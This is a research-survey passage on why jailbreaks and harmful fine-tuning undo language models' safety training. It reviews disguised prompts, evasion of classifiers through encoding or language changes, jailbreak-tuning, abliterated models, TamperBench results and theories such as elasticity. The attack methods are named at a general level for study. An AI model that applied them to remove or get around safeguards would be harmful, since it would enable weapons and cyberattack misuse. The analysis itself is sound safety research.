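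| Disguise | Harmfulness before reply | Refusal before reply | Both signals during reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request presented as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

This evidence suggests that a model can fail to detect the harm in a request but detect it while writing the answer. But for each kind of attack, the researchers measured the signals in the reply at the token where they peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

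The two studies tested different things. *HARC* compared jailbroken replies with ordinary harmless ones, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing harmful and harmless replies produced under the same disguise, and followed the replies for longer. The *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments suggest how both results could be true. Probes detected harm more accurately at reinserted formatting markers than at a reply's own last token, so the information may persist deep into a reply but become hard to detect at ordinary tokens.

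A model's activations before the first word of its reply often predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a linear probe on these activations predicted success with an AUC of 0.971 to 0.976. The 300 examples came from only 50 requests, each tried with the model in six different states, so the probe may do less well on new requests.

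### The comparison with image classifiers

A jailbreak may just be an input on which the model makes a mistake. Similarly, an imperceptible change to a photograph can make an image classifier give it the wrong label, and nobody concludes that the classifier had a hidden wish to do so. Zhang, Liu and colleagues draw this comparison themselves. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ forms, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so no training can cover them all.

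Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which draw out abilities the model has, from adversarial images, which cause errors. A classifier needs no special knowledge to choose a wrong label from its list, but a language model is very unlikely to accidentally write working instructions for making a drug. Lack of robustness can explain why the refusal failed, and retained knowledge can explain what the model wrote next. The comparison with adversarial images is therefore compatible with the weak reading of the argument, that only capabilities survive. But it removes most of the support that jailbreaks might seem to give the strong reading, that unaligned values survive too.

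Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as one for help killing a frozen program. A poorly placed boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests would explain both these refusals and successful jailbreaks, while a suppressed wish to do harm would not explain the refusals.

The comparison with adversarial images suits some jailbreaks better than others. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured how far prompts lie from normal ones in activation space, allowing for how much activations usually vary. The median distance was 7.1 for prompts with automatically optimized additions and 2.7 for both plain harmful and harmless prompts. Like adversarial images, the optimized prompts are abnormal inputs that an algorithm found by search. Role-play prompts, by contrast, are ordinary language and rely on an ability that developers often want a model to have.

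### What would separate the explanations

If a jailbroken model causes harm that nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user about unrelated matters, that is some evidence of a broader harmful disposition.

In one such experiment, described in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight harmful answers in a prompt and then asked the model 64 questions, many of them open-ended questions about its values and character. They also analysed 35 questions separately, leaving out any close to topics such as finance, medicine or crime. The effect of the same harmful answers differed by 30 to 32 percentage points depending on whether the prompt presented them as examples of how to behave or as other people's documents. Harmful text was necessary for the effect but not sufficient. This looks more like a model taking its role from the context than one revealing fixed values, although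 a model that takes up a harmful role so easily may still be dangerous.

Different jailbreaks may depend on the same small part of a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights greatly reduced harmful replies under several jailbreaks, while removing random weights did not. Removing weights chosen for their role in writing malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, yet the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. If jailbreaks only caused unpredictable errors, there would be no reason to expect so many kinds of harmful reply to depend on the same few weights.

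This result supports the view that the capability survives safety training, but the same study gives a reason not to treat it as a general disposition to misbehave. The researchers also examined emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area begins to misbehave in others. Deleting the weights behind harmful replies did not prevent emergent misalignment, but deleting a different small set of weights reduced it. Complying with harmful requests and misbehaving more generally therefore seem to depend on at least partly different weights.

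A more decisive test would compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the harmful material. If the same jailbreak drew equally dangerous answers from both, the attack could not depend on anything from that material that safety training had left in the model.

### Classifiers around hosted models

Developers can argue that a hosted model doesn't have to resist every jailbreak by itself, because the provider can run separate classifiers that block dangerous prompts before the model sees them and dangerous responses before the user does. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that checking responses has an advantage, because an attacker can make a prompt look innocent, but a response that serves the attacker's purpose has to contain something harmful.

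Attackers can disguise replies as well, for example by asking for them in an encoded form. Wei and colleagues warn that a classifier that can't decode the text will miss what a more capable model can write. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that changing the language or formatting can also get past filters, and they recommend combining several kinds of protection.

The value of each safeguard depends on how it performs against someone trying to defeat it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that blocks requests based on a model's activations. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 that attackers had adapted to the defences. A second probe, in an earlier layer, was better at telling apart two collections of harmless text than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topics. A provider that counted these probes as two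 independent safeguards would overestimate its protection.

Tests of complete systems show that jailbreaking has become harder, at least in some areas. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to attack leading models and their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that jailbreaks for biological misuse took the experts 40 times as long to find in the later one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours and adds that protection varies between companies. The experts still found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against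 the best-defended systems.

If a jailbreak takes several hours of expert work, that will deter many casual users and give the provider time to notice repeated attempts and close the account. But the time a jailbreak takes depends on the whole system, so it can rise because the classifiers improved, even if the model kept all its harmful knowledge.

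## How little further training removes the safeguards

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker has to use it again with each request. But someone who can train the model further can remove its refusals once and then ask for anything in plain words. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this takes little training.

### Ten examples in 2023

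OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of its main commercial models. Customers could change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ten harmful requests with compliant answers for less than $0.20, after which it would follow nearly any harmful instruction. They tested it on 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Llama 2 7B Chat also lost most of its safeguards after similar training on 10 to 100 examples. Developers use thousands or millions of examples to build in such safeguards.

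Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about 11 different kinds of harm, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must already have contained most of the information it wrote after the further training. The experiment is therefore good evidence for premise 2, at least with respect to knowledge.

Qi and colleagues expected providers to start screening the data that customers upload, so they also wrote ten examples with no openly toxic content that taught the model to put obedience first. These worked about as well. Training the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions, also made them less safe, though to a lesser degree. They suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils might therefore weaken the safeguards without noticing.

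Hossain and colleagues note in *TamperBench* that providers of fine-tuning services now moderate training data. This stops the crudest attacks, but customers can get around it by mixing a small share of harmful examples into harmless data, or by training a model to misbehave only when it sees a trigger. A provider can also change how the training works, for example by using the loss that protects the first tokens of a reply, or repair the model afterwards.

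### Testing 21 open models

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of ways to make models resist tampering and had tested them in almost as many ways. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. *TamperBench* is an attempt at a common test. It covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

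Hossain and colleagues attacked each model in nine ways:

- Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate an accident. One changes all the weights, and the other uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful data, by changing all the weights, with LoRA, or in several languages.
- Three use "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model on harmful answers to requests that contain a jailbreak. The jailbreak is a trigger phrase, an unusual style, or an instruction that competes with refusing.
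- One leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

An attack's success depends on its settings, so a study that tries only one setting can make a weak defence look strong. Hossain and colleagues therefore used an automated search to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. To limit lost ability, they considered only trials in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10 percent, and for each pair they report the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score.

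This cap matters because StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a reply is, and a specific, convincing reply can still be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues searched without the cap, full fine-tuning made Qwen3 8B very compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent, leaving a model of little use to an attacker. MMLU-Pro was also a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

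Even with the cap, the worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference. Jailbreak-tuning with competing instructions did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models and had an average score of 0.84, while ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, or 0.81 with LoRA. However, the attack on internal representations was much milder against the larger models.

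Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, to an average of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. This probably overstates the risk of removing safeguards by accident, since the search picked the most harmful of 40 trials and a careless customer would not be trying to find the most harmful result.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two larger models, with only 64 harmful examples. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, both somewhat higher than their 8-billion-weight versions. Size alone evidently gives no protection, at least up to 70 billion weights.

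### Whether post-training leaves any resistance

If safety training had a lasting effect, a post-trained model should be harder to corrupt than its base model. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score after the malicious attacks. The judge here is a small model fine-tuned for the purpose. Its scores are lower than the main judge's but show the same pattern.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
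|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training made the Qwen models slightly more resistant to tampering and the Llama models slightly less. After tampering, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B both refused about 10 percent of the time, but the post-trained version had a higher StrongREJECT score because its harmful answers were a little more specific and convincing. This suggests that the model kept the skill at answering questions that it had learned in post-training, rather than that its safety training backfired. The post-trained version of Qwen3 4B refused more often than the base version (15 percent against 9) and also wrote slightly worse harmful answers. In Qwen3 8B, the difference in refusals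 nearly disappeared.

Small models can look resistant to tampering because they write worse answers. Qwen3 0.6B scored lower than Qwen3 8B after tampering for this reason, though their base versions refused at similar rates.

The refusal rates matter more than the total scores for the argument against post-hoc correction. After an attack, a Llama model that Meta had trained extensively to be safe refused no more often than one that had never had this training, so the attack removed whatever refusal the safety training had added.

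### How the hardened models did

The five hardened models had received extra training against tampering. Some of this training was meant to disrupt harmful representations, and some simulated attacks. Most of it gave no protection against malicious attacks. One method, CRL, reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning from an average score of 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious attacks the model averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model.

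TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, did better, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. After malicious tampering, the model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended version. But the TAR model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45. Some of the loss came from wrongly formatted answers, but a more lenient judge raised the score only to 24 percent. Part of TAR's resistance seems to come from damage to the model.

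Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights each, producing another 21 defended models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT after malicious attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data as CTRL did similar damage, so the data or the settings may be at fault rather than CTRL itself.

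Some defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack limited to 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, this attack scored 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 against a defence called Booster, once the researchers had tuned its settings. On the Llama 3 8B base model, though, Booster lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength attack still scored 0.82 or higher against both of the defences they tuned. These defences might therefore help a company that limits how its customers can fine-tune, but nobody can impose such limits on a person who has downloaded the weights.

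### Willingness and ability

A high StrongREJECT score after tampering means that the model is willing to help. It says much less about whether the help would be any good, particularly for weapons, where the difficult parts are technical. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately and then combined them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

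Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Another language model wrote the 1,111 requests, which cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. The answer counted is whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, so refusals don't affect accuracy. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability after someone removes the safeguards, minus the capability before.

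A model that scores 85 percent on the questions and complies with 4 percent of dangerous requests would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.85 × 0.04, or about 0.03. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95 percent without changing accuracy, the capability rises to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. For a weaker model with 55 percent accuracy and the same compliance rates, the gap would be 0.50.

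The real results for the Llama 3 family were similar. The original models typically complied with under 5 percent of the biological requests. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, or after the removal of the refusal direction, models complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on the biology questions barely changed, and ranged from around 55 percent for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, to around 85 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. The gap in danger between the original and modified models therefore widened with size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5. Because the safeguards suppressed compliance even as the models' knowledge grew, a developer who tested only the released versions would have seen roughly the same danger at every size.

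Fine-tuning also made the models 10 to 30 percentage points worse at answering harmless trivia questions, although their multiple-choice scores showed no damage. Removing the refusal direction caused almost no such decline.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is crude. A model that knew nothing and always complied would score 0.25 by guessing among four options. Knowing the right answer to a harmless question is also much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. The safety gap is therefore better evidence that knowledge survives safety training than that the knowledge is enough to cause a disaster.

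OpenAI tried to measure the danger more directly before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. Then they trained the larger version of the model to be good at biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and separately trained it to be good at hacking.

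The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task most models rarely refuse. It beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time, by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the others. Its average on four outside tests was similar to o3's.

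Retraining did little to improve hacking ability. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Every model failed completely in simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which a little specialised training didn't fix.

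OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers judged even the retrained model to be below its "High" level of risk in both areas. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the attack was far more expensive than anything in *TamperBench*. Two features of the study limit what it shows about safety training. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, so the model may have had less dangerous knowledge to suppress than most. The researchers also did no further pretraining on the missing material, which they say might have produced larger gains.

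Little further training is needed to remove the safeguards on an open-weight model. In August 2025 this was not yet very dangerous, because the model studied was not capable enough. Wallace and colleagues warned that removing safeguards could become more dangerous, even through a series of releases that each added only a little capability.

### Open models in late 2026

At hacking, open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed models. The UK's AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap through most of 2025 at 6 to 10 months. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and they got past this by asking again a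 few times.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was less critical of GLM-5.2 and judged its safeguards "mixed". They allowed the development of cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, but they seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open models. CAISI adds that these differences matter little for people who run the model themselves, because they can circumvent the safeguards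 anyway.

More capable open models followed within months. CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, but the screening and monitoring protect only the copies it runs itself.

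Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. It rates GLM-5.3's ability to build complete cyberattacks as strong, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of that ability. In one test with known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The finding that gpt-oss had little hacking ability for an attacker to unlock no longer holds for the best open models. There is less public evidence on biology.

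### Models with the safeguards already removed

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of training it. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) counted more than 6,500 models there whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. One of the labels, "abliterated", usually means that someone has deleted the refusal direction from the weights. The count doesn't measure how capable these models are or how many people use them, and it probably includes many versions of the same few originals.

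Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that another version by the same creator was still available in November, along with similar models from other people. The creator says that second version refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

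Companies have begun to sell such models too. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that one start-up offers a version of GLM-5.3 for security testing and other work that mainstream models decline. The company says it removed the refusals and preserved the model's reasoning and programming ability. Its models still refuse to write about self-harm or produce sexual material involving children.

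Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safety training, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model "into an answering machine" and nothing more. This is the weak reading of the argument, that a model without safeguards is dangerous only when dangerous people use it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different.

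So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, nobody had publicly attributed a major attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time, and attackers have no reason to announce which model they used.

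## Theories of why further training undoes safety training

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, partly because safety training acts mainly on the first words of a reply, which a few training steps can change. But this doesn't explain why harmless training would make a model less safe rather than more cautious. Researchers have proposed two general theories. One is that a model best retains what it learned from the most data. The other is that safety depends on a few directions in the space of the model's weights, and ordinary training curves towards them.

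### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a compressor of all its training data, because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A standard coding method needs −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 needs one bit and one with probability 1/8 needs three. Pretraining and SFT both reduce the average number of bits.

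Their idealized model represents the possible replies as a branching tree and keeps only as many levels as it has room for. Each branch's probability is its average across the datasets, weighted by their sizes, so a dataset a thousand times as large as another has a thousand times as much influence.

The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining data, a smaller one D₂, such as the alignment data, and a still smaller D₃, which represents later fine-tuning and disturbs the model's fit to the other two. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Then

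dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl),

where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, l is the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The disturbance harms the fit to the smaller dataset about k times as much.

Suppose the pretraining data outnumber the alignment data 1,000 to 1. If a disturbance raises the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the alignment data by about 1 bit per token, provided the constant factor is 1. In the proof, this factor is 1/α², where α describes how unevenly probability is spread over the possible replies. With α = 5, the loss on the alignment data would rise by 0.04 bits per token, still 40 times the rise on the pretraining data. For Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining to alignment data would be about 130 to 1 if all of its post-training counted as alignment.

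Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the stiff one by a millimetre stretches the weak one by a metre. Stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and stretch represents the change in the model's fit to that dataset. They call the resulting behaviour elasticity, which combines resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, with rebound, the tendency of a more deeply aligned model to return to that behaviour faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea from whole datasets to single training examples.

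The most doubtful assumption is that the model learns all three datasets at once, because developers train on them in sequence. Suppose refusals make up 10 percent of the replies to harmful requests in the pretraining data and all of them in the alignment data. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the averaged model would refuse (1,000 × 0.1 + 1) / 1,001 of the time, or about 10.1 percent, so it would be barely aligned even before further training. Real chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so recent training must count for far more than its share of the data.

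The theorem's further claim that the disturbance worsens both fits can't be right when the disturbance is very small. The averaged model already compresses the two original datasets together as well as any single set of probabilities could, so a tiny change lengthens one compressed dataset by as much as it shortens the other. (The formula for γ also has the opposite sign from the one its explanation requires.) The asymmetry remains after this correction. If the later data in the example contain no refusals, the fit to the alignment data worsens by about 1,000 times as much per reply as the fit to the pretraining data improves.

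The remaining assumption that text is a string of zeros and ones is mostly a convenience, since any vocabulary can be written that way. Assuming that the datasets are independent is more serious, because pretraining text includes many refusals and much decent conduct, which might support the alignment data. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is a third assumption, that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

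### What the elasticity experiments measured

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model after every third of the training. They then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones (forward) and later versions on the replies of earlier ones (backward). Backward training had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest difference was 0.2268 for backward training against 0.3229 for forward training, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

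The results are consistent, but the losses also depend on how predictable the target replies are. If a model's replies become more varied as fine-tuning proceeds, the later replies will be harder to learn even without any pull towards pretraining.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher before the negative training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained behaviour. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (tested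 from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

A faster fall from a higher score is to be expected, because a well-aligned model gives negative examples a lower probability, so training on them changes its weights more. The better-aligned models' lower final scores are harder to explain this way. But the negative data also push a model towards bad behaviour, so it is difficult to isolate a pull from pretraining. The models also rebounded when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, so elasticity, if it exists, is not specific to safety.

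### A different explanation of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound by what the model currently does, without a special role for the amount of pretraining data. SFT raises the probability of the training replies and lowers the probability of what the model would otherwise have written. They call the effect of this lowering on alignment the rebound force. In the simplest case, with a single token and no interaction between tokens, it is

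−s₊C₊ + s₋C₋,

where s₊ and s₋ are the probabilities that the model behaves well or badly. C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated each kind of behaviour is, as the sum of the squared probabilities of the different replies within it. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time and always in the same words. C₊ is then 1, and the first term is −0.9. If it chose evenly among ten different refusals, C₊ would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the term would shrink to −0.09. A second force, from the new training data, can strengthen or oppose the rebound.

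The theory therefore predicts that a model trained on varied refusals will keep them longer. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed sentence to replies rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or harmless instructions. Among models at the same level of safety, those with narrower safety data lost their safety faster. This held even with the harmless instructions, although a 2026 experiment described later found no rebound under harmless fine-tuning.

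Safety training also had an effect that lasted after the safe behaviour was gone. The researchers trained models to be safe, reversed the training until they were no safer than at the start, and then trained them to be safe again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. In one run, Gemma's average log probability per token on the original safe replies was −1.376 before any of this training and −1.041 after 1,024 steps of safety training and the reversal, so each token was on average about 40 percent more probable. Elasticity alone does not explain why models that behave alike differ depending on how they were trained.

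The same happened with bad behaviour. Models that had learned to misbehave and then been corrected relearned the misbehaviour faster. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces, which is impractical in a large model, so their experiments show only that the pattern fits the theory. The mathematics also assumes that fine-tuning is short and that the interactions between training examples stay roughly stable during it.

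### Safety along sharply curved directions

Fine-tuning a model on school mathematics can make it less safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with why this is puzzling. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each of its billions of weights. If safety depends on only a few directions in that space, training on an unrelated task should almost never move the model along them. For a random step, the expected share of the squared length that falls in d chosen directions out of n is d/n. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in ten million.

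The theory measures lost alignment as the fall in the average log probability of good replies. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the loss is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to movement in each direction. A direction with high sensitivity is sharply curved. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5 along the first and 0.00005 along the second.

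Springer and colleagues then state three conditions under which harmless training should damage safety:

1. A few sharply curved directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity.
2. The new task's first training steps run almost at right angles to those directions.
3. The curvature of the new task's own loss bends the path of training towards them.

A toy model with two weights, x and y, illustrates the third condition. Safety depends only on y, with a curvature of 8, and the new task's loss is −x − xy. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the direction of steepest descent is exactly along x, so safety seems unaffected. But once x has grown, raising y also lowers the loss, so the path bends toward y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the lost alignment is about ½ × 8 × (t²/2)² = t⁴. That is about 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2, so doubling the time multiplies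 the loss of alignment by 16.

In the general case, the theory gives a lower bound on lost alignment early in training that grows in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions, γ is the strength of the bending and t is training time. If the first steps already run along the sensitive directions, as they might with openly harmful examples, lost alignment grows with t² instead. The theory also predicts that a defence which blocks the sensitive directions only at the start will fail later, as the path curves and the directions rotate.

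The proof's lower bound, however, subtracts an error term that can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times. The theorem therefore guarantees a loss of safety only if the bending is strong enough to outweigh the error before the short-time approximations break down. The toy model avoids this problem because its loss of safety has no error term.

The theory also assumes that the aligned model starts out perfect on the safety skill in question and that training moves downhill continuously, whereas real training takes separate steps. An appendix relaxes the first assumption but still requires lost alignment to grow roughly quadratically near the starting point.

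The researchers tested the first condition by measuring gradients on 100 safe replies. A few directions dominated in every part of the models they examined. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 sensitive directions, however many the model really has. The earlier study that found no weight directions specific to safety doesn't contradict this condition, since safety could be sensitive to directions that other abilities also use.

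They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
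| 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Two of the harmless datasets left Llama as safe as before when Springer and colleagues used LoRA, although they describe the damage as unavoidable. To predict the damage, they calculated an overlap score by putting each model's actual weight change into the formula with F. When all the weights could change, the score separated bad advice and harmful answers from the harmless datasets. It did not clearly pick out the selected instructions, which raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, and it was unreliable for LoRA.

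The overlap score shows where the weights ended up, so it can't show that curvature moved them there. Nobody measured γ, which takes too much computation for these models, or checked whether the damage grows with the fourth power of time. The earlier experiment with database queries doesn't support that growth, because nearly all of the rise in attack success came within the first ten steps. But that experiment measured attack success rather than lost log probability, and the theory covers only the earliest stage of training, which may last fewer than ten steps.

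### Safety that later training masks

If later training often leaves earlier learning in place, safety training may survive it too. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) looked for surviving safety training in models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Two of these models, based on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, gave harmful replies to 33 and 45 percent, respectively, of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

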